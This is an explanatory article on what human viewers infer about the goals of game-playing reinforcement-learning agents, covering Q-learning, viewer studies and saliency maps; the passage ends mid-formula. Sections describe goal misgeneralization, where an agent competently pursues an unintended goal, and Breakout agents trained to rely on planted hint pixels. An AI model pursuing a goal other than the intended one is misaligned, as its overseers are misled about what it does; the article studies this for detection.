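# What people believe about game-playing reinforcement-learning agents after watching them play

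## Reinforcement-learning agents, goals and mental models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have long tested it on video games, which provide a score, a screen and unlimited retries. Viewers who see a trained agent steer Pac-Man round a maze soon say what it is trying to do, although nobody told the agent its task in words and a large table of numbers determines its moves. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how often such statements are right, both with people who know nothing about AI and with researchers. Understanding these tests requires some vocabulary, mainly because "goal" can mean several things here.

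### How an agent learns to play an Atari game

The standard method comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). Their agent received only the screen image, the list of legal joystick actions and the change in score after each move. They shrank each image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the last four into a neural network, because a single image leaves out too much of the situation. The network returned a value estimate, or Q-value, for each legal action. A Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

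At the start the estimates are worthless. Mnih and colleagues therefore had the agent move entirely at random at first, and cut the share of random moves to a tenth over the first million frames. The program stored each move with its result, drew old moves from the store at random, and adjusted the network so that the two sides of this equation came closer together:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

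Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount on later reward. If eating a dot earns a reward of 1, the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 5, and γ is 0.9, then the right-hand side is 5.5. If the network had estimated the move's value at 4, training raises that estimate. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for the earlier moves that led to the dot come to include its value too.

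The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. This kind of agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. *Back to Basics* (2018) briefly compares the two approaches.

The reward function is the rule that gave the agent points during training. The researcher writes it, and it may differ from the score on the screen. For example, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, which made learning steadier across games but left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one. A viewer who infers such an agent's goal from the on-screen score is assuming the wrong reward function.

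### Trained goal, pursued goal and strategy

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears a maze of dots while four ghosts give chase. Energy pills in the corners briefly make the ghosts edible. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents on this game, each with a different reward function. The first earned +1 for each dot, the second +1 for each energy pill and each ghost eaten, and the third +0.5 for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost 0.5 for every time step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

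The agent rewarded for staying alive has survival as its trained goal, meaning what the reward function rewarded. Its strategy is how it plays, perhaps loitering near a corner and eating the energy pill when ghosts close in. Its pursued goal is the outcome the policy steers towards when circumstances change, which can't be determined from the reward function. The pursued goal may well be survival, but energy pills and survival went together throughout training, so training could also have produced a policy that heads for energy pills even when nothing threatens it. In the ordinary maze, the two policies could look alike and receive about the same reward. In a maze without ghosts, the pill-seeking policy would still head for the corners.

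In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between an agent's "intended objective" and its "behavioral objective". They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal.

Even the goal an agent was trained on can be hard to describe in one line. The small Pac-Man game in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost. "It collects dots" and "it hunts ghosts" are both partly true of an agent trained on this game, and how true each is depends on how often a ghost comes within reach.

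### Why ordinary play fits many goals

A goal reading is a viewer's statement of what the agent is pursuing. The usual account of how people arrive at one comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. On their account, an observer assumes that agents take roughly efficient routes to their goals, and then runs that assumption backwards with Bayes' rule:

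P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing any movement. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable these movements would be if the agent had that goal.

They tested this on 16 people, who watched a small circle move through simple mazes with up to three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. The animation paused at chosen points, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was. As long as the path was about the shortest route to both A and B, viewers rated the two about equally likely. Once the circle had cleared an obstacle, one step towards either was enough for viewers to decide between them. The ratings depended on the layout of the maze as much as on the movement. When a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B and the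 circle went round the wall anyway, viewers lowered their ratings of B early, since a circle heading for B would have used the gap.

The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ratings. A crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.97, so the high correlation alone is weak evidence for the full Bayesian model. The case for that model depends on a small set of trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. Baker and colleagues also made the task easier by telling viewers that they were watching intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, and by showing the candidate goals on the screen. No one can assure a person watching an Atari agent that it is pursuing a goal, or that its goal is one of a known set.

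A constructed example shows what this means for Pac-Man. A viewer begins with a belief of 0.9 that the agent is collecting dots and 0.1 that it is trying to survive, which is reasonable given what the game is about. The agent moves down a corridor and eats the dots in it. That is what a dot collector would do, say with probability 0.6. It is also much of what a survivor would do, say with probability 0.5, because dots lie in nearly every corridor and a fleeing agent eats them in passing. The new belief in "collect dots" is

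(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.59 ≈ 0.92.

The viewer now feels that the agent's play has confirmed the reading, but the viewer's belief was already 0.9 before the game began and has risen only to 0.92. The result would be different if the viewer had instead seen the agent reach a fork, with a row of dots and a distant ghost on one side and an empty, safe corridor on the other, and take the corridor. A dot collector would do this with probability 0.1 and a survivor with probability 0.8. That one frame would lower the viewer's belief that the agent is a dot collector from 0.9 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53.

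A long recording may not make up for the lack of such a frame. Ten more corridors at 0.6 against 0.5 would lift a belief of 0.9 to 0.98 if they were independent evidence, but corridors from one run of one policy hardly are. The small edge of 0.6 over 0.5 is also the viewer's own guess, and if the two numbers are really equal, even a thousand corridors should not change the belief. Goals that the viewer never thought of are a worse problem. "Head for energy pills" had a prior of zero in this example, and no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero.

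Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, faces a formal version of the same problem. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its reward perfectly and keeps the same goal in new settings, and the observer can design those settings. In a game, the last condition is the easiest for researchers to meet. For example, *JAXtari* (2026), a toolkit of modifiable Atari games, can keep the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man caged in the centre. If an agent kept clearing the maze with nothing to flee from, it would be hard to argue that survival was its only goal, though a maze without roaming ghosts might be so unfamiliar to the agent that its moves meant little.

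### Whether a model-free agent can have a goal at all

Most of the agents in this field are model-free. They learn from the results of their moves without building an explicit model of how those moves will change the game, so "goal" and "intent" may not be the right words for them.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intent without planning. They start from a legal definition, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They substitute the reward function for wanting. For belief, they substitute the effect of training on the policy, which made an act more probable because it tended to produce the rewarded outcome. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far, because the agent cannot foresee what its move will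 do. They conclude that a model-free agent can be called intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Their argument also takes the agent's aim from the reward function, a step that the energy-pill example puts in doubt.

Psychologists tend to use the opposite classification. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* summarises a framework in which model-based choices are goal-directed by definition and model-free ones rest on habit. Devaluation tests distinguish the two. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, explain the test with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. After experimenters paired the food with a toxin, the rats stopped pressing, even though no food came during the test. Rats with much longer training kept pressing. By this standard, an Atari agent that has finished training seems habitual, because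 its policy no longer changes and it would keep eating dots even if a researcher made them worthless.

That verdict is doubtful for two reasons. First, psychologists dispute the test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when the devaluation is weak. Second, "model-free" describes only how an agent was trained, so the trained network may still plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports planning in such agents.

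A more radical position is that goals are a shorthand used by whoever is predicting a system's behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this predicts what it does. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system, never a property of the system alone, so several goal readings can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Their example is a mouse in a maze, which might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. Similarly, in a corridor with no ghost in sight, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing the goal "survive" as any other.

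This dispute matters less than one might expect for checking what viewers believe. Both camps can accept that "it is collecting dots" and "it is surviving" predict different moves at the fork, and anyone can observe which move the agent makes. The shorthand view does affect the scoring, because if two readings predict ordinary play equally well, it is odd to mark one of them wrong based on ordinary play alone.

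### Mental models and how studies measure them

A mental model is a person's working idea of how the agent decides. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) say that a good mental model lets people understand the system's behaviour and a very good one lets them predict it. Many studies try to improve mental models by showing viewers an explanation next to the game, most often a saliency map. This is a heat map over the game image that shows where changes to the picture would most affect the agent's output at that moment. Viewers have to work out for themselves why those areas matter.

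Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they ask viewers for something the model should produce. The most open-ended approach is to ask for a description in the viewer's own words. Descriptions can reveal misconceptions that no questionnaire would have listed, but they are slow to code by hand and somewhat favor articulate viewers. They also blur the distinctions above. For example, a viewer in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) said "It is trying to avoid the ice", which could describe a goal or only a strategy.

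Answers to "What will the agent do next?" are easier to score, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends the question as a way to glimpse a viewer's mental model. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the answer is easy to verify but point out that viewers may find it easy to guess, and that one move explains little about a game of hundreds or thousands of moves. A correct prediction also may not show which goal a viewer thinks the agent has. In the corridor example, a viewer who thinks the agent is pursuing dots and one who thinks it is trying to survive will both correctly predict "straight on".

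In some studies, participants watch two agents and choose which is better or which one to trust. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so accuracy above that shows that viewers noticed a difference between the agents. That difference may only be one of skill, however, and viewers may not know either agent's goal.

Asking viewers to choose an agent's goal from a list directly tests whether they can identify it. Towers and colleagues did this with their four Ms. Pac-Man agents, so chance level was 25 percent. The method requires several reward functions and a separately trained agent for each, and viewers see possible goals on the list that they might never have thought of themselves. Answers are scored against the goal each agent was trained to pursue, so if an agent had learned to pursue something else, a viewer who noticed this would be marked wrong.

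Confidence ratings are the easiest measure to collect and to misuse. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings measure only users' opinions, yet researchers often treat them as proof that an explanation works. Paired with accuracy scores, confidence ratings can reveal overconfidence. On their own, they cannot distinguish viewers who learned something from watching the agent play from those who were already confident beforehand.

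Gyevnar and Towers also list a measure that relates more closely to the agent's goal than any of these, which is to ask people what would have to change in the scene for the agent to act differently. If a viewer answers "take away the ghost", an experimenter can remove it and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

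## What people infer when they only watch an agent learn

An agent's goal is harder to infer before it has learned its task, because its early moves are poor evidence of what it is rewarded for. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Bernhard Hilpert and three co-authors showed people recordings from the whole course of an agent's training, with no saliency map or other explanation of its moves, and asked them what was going on.

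### Nine people and a frozen lake

The first study used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a figure must cross ice to a goal tile without falling into a hole. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores every Q-value in a table instead of estimating it with a neural network. Nine people watched, including five students who had encountered reinforcement learning before. The participants could not intervene, but the researchers asked them to imagine that they were the agent's teacher and to say aloud what they thought about its learning.

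The researchers sorted the resulting 264 statements by meaning and found four recurring themes. Fifty statements were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. The remaining 137 included descriptions of the scene and guesses about the agent's feelings. Only about one statement in eleven was about goals, although one of the two prompts asked why the agent was doing what it was doing. People who saw the training in six short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw two full-length videos.

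One viewer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function did not reward safety. The researchers think this shows that viewers project their own understanding of a task onto the agent. That seems plausible, since a person looking at holes in ice will think of danger. But an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid holes, because falling into one ends the attempt. The viewer may therefore have been right about the behaviour but wrong about the goal.

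The two readings predict different routes when the shortest path runs along the edge of a hole and a longer one keeps clear of it. If the agent's moves always take it where it aims, it would have a reason to take the longer path only if it pursued safety as well as, or instead of, the exit. The researchers did not test this, so which goal the agent pursued remains unknown. Another viewer thought the agent wanted to cross "as quick as possible". This reading has slightly more support, since discounting normally makes a short route worth more than a long one.

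The researchers suspect that their own set-up encouraged people to talk about the agent as if it were human. In FrozenLake, the agent appears as an elf-like figure, and the other prompt asked what was going on in its "brain". Nine participants are too few to show how common any of these ideas is.

### A cleaning robot and a pushing robot

For the second study, the researchers recruited 34 people online, 26 of them men, and replaced the elf with two service robots. One, a cone-shaped cleaning robot in a room of 8 by 8 tiles, earned reward for reaching two patches of dirt and the exit, and had to avoid breaking vases. The other, a robot arm, had to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient. It learned with a neural network, and its reward depended on the distances between the arm, box and target, with a bonus of 1,000 for delivery.

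The researchers saved copies of each policy at regular intervals during training, filmed what each copy did, and cut the film into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each of the six clips, viewers estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. They also answered an open question on each of the four themes, which makes 816 answers. The researchers split these into 1,105 statements and coded them:

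| Theme | What viewers attributed to the robot (number of statements) | Statements that it lacked this |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | achieving the task (276), doing it better (55), learning about the surroundings (13) | 4 |
| Knowledge | of the surroundings (89), of what to achieve (86), of how to do it (78) | 43 |
| Decision making | from expected outcomes (90), from experience (65), undirected or by trial and error (49) | 28 |
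| Learning mechanisms | from feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27) | 12 |

The largest number in the table is the least informative, because the researchers had told viewers before each task what the robot was supposed to do and what earned it reward. A viewer who wrote that its goal was to find the dirt and clean it may have been repeating the briefing. The 55 statements about doing the task better are more informative because viewers added something of their own. For instance, one viewer thought the arm was trying to "safely place" the medicine across the table. The arm's reward covered distance and contact, so this looks like the same error about safety that viewers made with FrozenLake. However, a story about caring for a frail patient encourages viewers to assume that safety matters, just as holes in ice do.

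The second study supports the four themes less strongly than the researchers believe, because they asked about each theme by name and the answers were almost certain to fall under those headings. The viewers' ratings are somewhat better evidence. On average, viewers rated all four themes above the neutral point for relevance to the robot's learning at every stage, and the ratings tended to rise as training went on. However, people may call a topic relevant simply because a researcher has raised it. The researchers also did not measure whether a second person would code the statements the same way.

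Viewers were good at judging progress. Their estimates rose steadily for both robots and closely followed the agents' actual progress, with the cleaning robot ahead early on and the pushing robot ahead later. Some of the rise may have come from viewers expecting later clips to look better, but that would not explain why the two robots changed places. However, the researchers measured actual progress by the reward each agent collected, which roughly corresponds to the clean floors and delivered boxes a viewer can see on the screen. Viewers were worse at judging how much an agent was learning at a given moment.

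### Exploration taken for aimlessness

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reexamined the same answers for misunderstandings. While the viewer who saw a concern for safety had credited the agent with too much, they found others who credited it with too little. Some mistook exploration for randomness, the lack of a goal, or a failure to learn ("The robot is not learning here at all"). Others overlooked gradual improvement and thought a success was accidental. A third group thought the robot had the wrong priorities, such as caring so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

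According to Baker and colleagues, observers expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, so exploration will mislead them. Suppose a viewer expects a robot that wants the exit to step towards it with probability 0.8, and an aimless robot to do so with probability 0.5. While exploring, the robot takes five steps towards the exit and five away. The probability of that sequence is about 0.0001 (0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵) if the robot wants the exit and about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰) if it is aimless. A viewer who began undecided should now be about 90 percent sure that the robot is aimless.

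This viewer is right in one sense, because early in training the robot has a trained goal but hardly any pursued goal. "It isn't learning" is a different claim, about whether the Q-values are changing, and a viewer can infer little about that from the robot's route.

A small calculation shows how learning can go unseen. Suppose all Q-values start at zero, the exit gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.95. Each update closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. When the robot first reaches the exit, only the value of its last move changes, from 0 to 0.1. A second arrival by the same route raises that value to 0.19 and the value of the move before it to 0.0095. The value of the tenth move from the end stays at zero until the tenth arrival. Someone watching the robot at that point on the route would see no improvement in its choices between its first success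 and its ninth, even though values closer to the exit had changed with every arrival.

Hilpert and colleagues simulated a version of the cleaning task with these settings and tracked the average size of the last five corrections to the Q-values. The largest corrections came in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rate of reward had visibly risen. They propose showing this quantity to human teachers as a sign of "insight", but have not yet tested whether it helps. The simulated agent differed from the one the 34 people watched. It received half as much reward for dirt as for the exit, whereas the original received the same for both, and it trained for 300 episodes instead of 10,000. The simulation makes it plausible that viewers can miss learning, but it doesn't prove that any particular viewer was wrong.

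Some of the viewers may have been right. The simulated robot began with a tenth of its moves set to be random, so "randomly" fairly describes part of what such an agent does. Each attempt on the screen came from a saved copy of the policy, so the learning had happened between attempts rather than during them.

It is also unclear how common the error is. *Grounding Insight* describes these misreadings as frequent but gives no counts. Of the 1,105 statements in the original coding, only 4 denied that the robot had goals and only 12 denied that it was learning. But a question like "What goals do you think the robot has?" discourages the answer "none", so the true rate could well be higher.

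The same 34 people also said how they would help the robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed their 204 answers. One viewer thought the cleaning robot seemed to "wonder around aimlessly until it stumbles into dirt". One piece of advice was "Give it a goal". Some viewers wanted to add new sensors or a gripping hand, and one wrote that the robot "needs to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", although Q-learning, which it already used, is a program for doing that. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers who see a lack of direction will naturally try to explain the goal or demonstrate part of the task. That could be wasted effort if the agent only needs more attempts. But nobody in this study taught a robot, so it can't show whether such advice would have slowed the learning.

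### What StarCraft players looked for and missed

The robot videos were short and showed one agent doing one thing. In a busier game, viewers also have to choose where to look. Researchers at Oregon State University first studied this in StarCraft II, where two players gather resources, build bases, scout each other and fight. They later ran a strategy-game experiment with 124 non-experts.

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, recruited 20 students who had at least ten hours' experience of the game and were not studying computer science. In pairs, the students watched a 16-minute recorded match, which they could pause and rewind, and tried to make sense of one player, who they believed was an unfinished AI with some flaws. Both players were human professionals, because the researchers had found no AI that played well enough for their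 purpose.

The students believed that the player was an AI. One decided that it "must have been programmed to spam". Another noticed that it sometimes behaved like a person, but thought the AI might be trying to act like a human, and so could keep the belief despite evidence against it. No other group watched the match with the true labels, so it is hard to say how much the label changed what people saw. There was also no trained policy to check their interpretations against, so the study is better evidence of what viewers pay attention to than of how accurately they interpret an agent.

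The students mostly asked what was happening. Of the 202 questions they asked aloud, 148 were about the state of the game or what a player had done, and only 21 were about why a player had or hadn't done something. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so these proportions mostly reflect what four people asked. About half of the "why" questions came after something unexpected. Two pairs asked none and remarked that the play was standard. If viewers of trained agents behave the same way, they will rarely question an agent whose play fits the goal they have already assumed.

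The students also missed events that they themselves considered important. Penney and colleagues asked them to write down every decision that was critical to the outcome. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new bases, which give a player more resources to fight with. The match contained eight such events, and only one pair caught them all. The researchers could trace nine of the misses to a distraction, and eight of the nine involved units that were fighting or about to fight. Some pairs even missed a base that a player built 90 seconds into the match, when the game had only 13 objects. The students missed scouting even more. They noted it in the first few minutes and then almost stopped once fighting began, although the players kept scouting throughout.

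Professional commentators were better at this. The Oregon group found 18 remarks about scouting in a broadcast of the same match, most of them made after the point where the students had lost interest. But commentators miss things too. In one of the ten professional matches that Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied in *How the Experts Do It*, two commentators were following a fight and missed a player losing an entire base elsewhere.

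The commentators rarely gave reasons either. Of the 1,024 explanations Dodge and colleagues collected from them, 595 described what was happening, 376 described what could happen next, and only 33 covered why a player had or hadn't done something. The researchers suggest that a knowledgeable audience may not need the reasons, or that commentators don't have time to give them, because they would have to connect the present to something earlier while the match carries on. Commentators often put a description next to a prediction and left listeners to work out the motive. That is efficient when the player is human and the listener knows the game. With a trained agent, the listener would be supplying a human motive for a move the policy may have learned for some other reason.

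### Experts watching an agent that kept winning

Penney, Dodge and colleagues got a chance to study a real agent when DeepMind released matches played by AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program trained partly on human games and partly by reinforcement learning. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021) analysed what the live commentators said and later reviews of the recordings by MaNa and the commentator Artosis. AlphaStar was plainly trained to win, but the experts had trouble working out the purpose of individual moves.

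In one game AlphaStar put up a pylon, a cheap support building, inside MaNa's base. Artosis at first called it about as worthless as anything could be, but after about eight minutes of analysis he decided it was a worthwhile sacrifice because it gained time for an attack. MaNa, already four games down, had assumed during play that such oddities belonged to a "master plan". When he went through the recording, he said that AlphaStar's play had made no sense to him and that he should have won. The two experts had changed their views in opposite directions. AlphaStar's winning streak probably encouraged them to look for a purpose, because it was hard to dismiss a strange move by an opponent that had not yet lost. But when AlphaStar marched its whole army back and forth in response to a single enemy transport, Artosis called it "bugged out" and didn't look for a plan.

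MaNa also complained that he could see no tendencies in how AlphaStar played. It usually left the entrance to its base open, which most professionals consider a mistake, but in one game it built a wall there. Penney and colleagues point to a possible reason. "AlphaStar" was the name for five differently configured networks, so MaNa may have been looking for one player's habits in games played by several.

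The best-supported interpretation was about AlphaStar's extra workers. Human players put about 16 workers on the minerals at a base, because more add little, but AlphaStar often had more than 20. Artosis checked the income display repeatedly and found that AlphaStar was earning more than its opponents, which showed that the extra workers had an effect. He suggested that they might be there to replace workers killed in raids, or to move to the next base as soon as it opened. He also warned against trying to "rationalize everything" the agent did. The recordings fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require changing the game, for example so that AlphaStar could never open another base, and seeing whether it still trained the extra workers.

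## Students judge two Breakout agents, first without and then with saliency maps

Recordings like those of AlphaStar show only what an agent does, while saliency maps also give clues to what it responds to. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a way to make these maps for Atari agents. They used the maps to interpret strong agents in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and tested whether the maps helped 31 students spot an agent that was playing well for the wrong reason.

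### How blurring the screen produces a map

Each agent's network has two outputs. The first is a set of scores, one per action, which the network converts into the probability of choosing each action. The second is an estimate of the future reward the agent can expect from its current situation.

To find out how much a spot on the screen matters, the researchers blur it and run the network again. They mix a blurred copy of the current frame into the original through a soft-edged mask, so that only the area around the chosen pixel is blurred. They leave earlier frames, which the network partly remembers, unchanged. The researchers preferred a blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour that the network might respond to. Blurring the ball leaves it roughly where it was but gives the network less information about its exact position.

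The saliency of the spot at row i and column j is half the squared change in the output:

S_policy(i, j) = ½ × Σ (u_a − u′_a)²

S_value(i, j) = ½ × (V − V′)²

Here u_a is the score of action a on the original frame, u′_a is its score after the blur, and the sum runs over all actions. V and V′ are the value estimates before and after the blur. The researchers repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 blurs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They enlarge the result and lay it over the game, usually in blue for the policy and red for the value.

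Suppose a simplified Breakout agent gives a score of 2.0 to moving left, 0.5 to staying put and 0.1 to moving right. With the ball blurred, the scores become 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The changes are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 1.52, and the ball's saliency is half of that, 0.76. Blurring a brick in the far corner changes the scores only to 1.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the brick's saliency is 0.01. On the map, the ball would be bright and the brick almost invisible. If blurring the ball also lowered the value estimate from 3.0 to 2.2, the ball's saliency on the value map would be 0.32.

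The formula can give high saliency to parts of the screen that don't affect the agent's choice. If blurring the score display raised all three action scores by 1, the display would have a saliency of 1.5, about twice that of the ball, but the agent would choose exactly as before because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, criticise the formula for adding up the changes over all actions. In their chess example, the saliency map highlights the white queen because removing it would change the value of the whole position, although the queen plays no part in the move the program chose.

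*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) provides evidence for this criticism. Huber and colleagues replaced the learned weights in the last layer of four agents' networks with random numbers. That layer affects the agent's choice most directly, so a faithful map should change a lot. The maps made with the Greydanus formula changed relatively little. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended far more on what the network had learned. However, Huber and colleagues' agents output Q-values, which tend to rise and fall together as a game goes well or badly. Greydanus and colleagues' agents estimate value separately, so the problem may be smaller for them.

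### Two agents that play alike

A map can only help people spot a bad agent if it looks different from a good agent's map. To check whether the maps differ, Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and trained both a flawed agent and a sound one to copy a strong "expert" agent. For the flawed agent, these pixels showed the expert's most likely move, but for the sound agent they had random values. The flawed agent could therefore copy the expert by using the hint pixels, while the sound one had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the bricks.

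The researchers did this in three games and stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents were scoring at or above human level. They could not tell the flawed agents from the sound ones by watching them play. The agents looked alike for the whole game, whereas the dot collector and the survivor in Pac-Man make the same moves only in the corridor. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the flawed agents' maps were bright at the hint pixels.

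Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the right answer themselves. That limits how far the result extends to ordinary agents, but Greydanus and colleagues planted a flaw because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary agent.

Neither agent learned by reinforcement. They were trained to match the expert's moves, with no reward for breaking bricks, so if "trained goal" applies to them at all, both had the same one. A counterfactual test could distinguish them. If the hints pointed left whenever the ball went right, the flawed agent should follow the hints and miss, while the sound agent should play as before. Greydanus and colleagues do not report trying this. Their evidence that the flawed agent relied on the hints is how they trained it and the effect of blurring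 the pixels.

### What the students answered

The 31 students, all at Oregon State University, first watched videos of the flawed and the sound Breakout agent without maps and answered several multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed agent | 48.4% (15 students) | 25.8% (8) |
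| The sound agent | 35.5% (11) | 58.1% (18) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

Chance alone would often produce a split like the 15 to 11 in the first column, which fits the researchers' own failure to tell the agents apart. Only five students said they couldn't tell, although the videos best supported that answer.

The students also said which piece of visual information they thought each agent mainly used. For the flawed agent, 67.7 percent (21 students) named the ball without maps, and the same share named the hint pixels with maps. Some students still chose the ball with maps, since both it and the hint pixels lit up in some frames. For the sound agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 percent without maps to 32.3 percent with them, probably because the maps also lit up the paddle and the bricks. A sound agent surely needs the ball, so it isn't clear that the new answers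 were better.

Although 21 students named the hint pixels, only 18 chose the sound agent as more robust, so at least three of those who named the pixels did not choose that agent. A student can notice what an agent uses without deciding that this makes it fragile. A student might reasonably think that an agent with a reliable hint on every frame has a robust strategy, unless someone mentions that the hints could disappear.

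### How much of the change came from the maps

Every student saw the maps second, and no separate group watched the plain videos twice. Some of the change may therefore have come from seeing the same clips again, or from students taking the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Their written answers are some evidence against this, since students generally said they had switched after seeing that the flawed agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

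The sample was also small. The sound agent gained a net seven students, but the published percentages don't show how many switched in each direction. If seven switched to it and none switched away, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1.6 percent of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure would be about 9 percent.

The question about visual information was easier than it looks, because the map displayed the answer. Gyevnar and Towers raise a similar problem with tests in which the explanation already contains the answer, so viewers don't need to think. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks. The planted flaw partly guards against that, since the researchers could compare the students' answers with the training the agents had received.

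The flaw was also unusually easy to see because it sat in one place at the edge of the screen and had nothing to do with Breakout. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers instead of game agents. They trained some dog-breed classifiers to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about such cues, the flawed classifiers got a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with saliency maps. The maps made these people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Even among people who had been warned, the median with saliency maps was 3. In a separate analysis, the maps often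 highlighted the cue when the classifier wasn't using it, so a highlighted cue doesn't always mean that the classifier relies on it.

Flaws that nobody planted may be even harder to notice. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains that Pong keeps the opponent's paddle level with the ball, so an agent can play well by following that paddle and ignoring the ball. A viewer who saw the opponent's paddle highlighted on a saliency map would probably find that sensible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents rely on similar shortcuts throughout the Atari games.

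Researchers have continued to plant flaws in agents. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Olson and colleagues in which non-experts examined a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 percent when they saw counterfactual images, altered frames in which the agent would have acted differently. Rachum and colleagues propose giving an AI coding agent a broken game agent and an explanation method, instead of asking people to name the flaw. The coding agent would try to repair the game agent and be scored on how well the game agent then played. The researchers have published the design but no results yet.

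Greydanus and colleagues report no questions about the agents' goals. A student could have answered all the reported questions correctly while believing that both agents were trying to break as many bricks as possible. The survey is some evidence that saliency maps can correct a belief about what information an agent uses, which is only one part of a mental model of the agent.

### Maps of whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man

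Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, came closer to the question of goals. They asked people why Pac-Man had made a particular move and where it would go next. Their participants saw object saliency maps, a method that Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe in more detail. A program finds the ghosts, dots and other objects by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. It paints over one object with the background colour, runs the network again, and calculates

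w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

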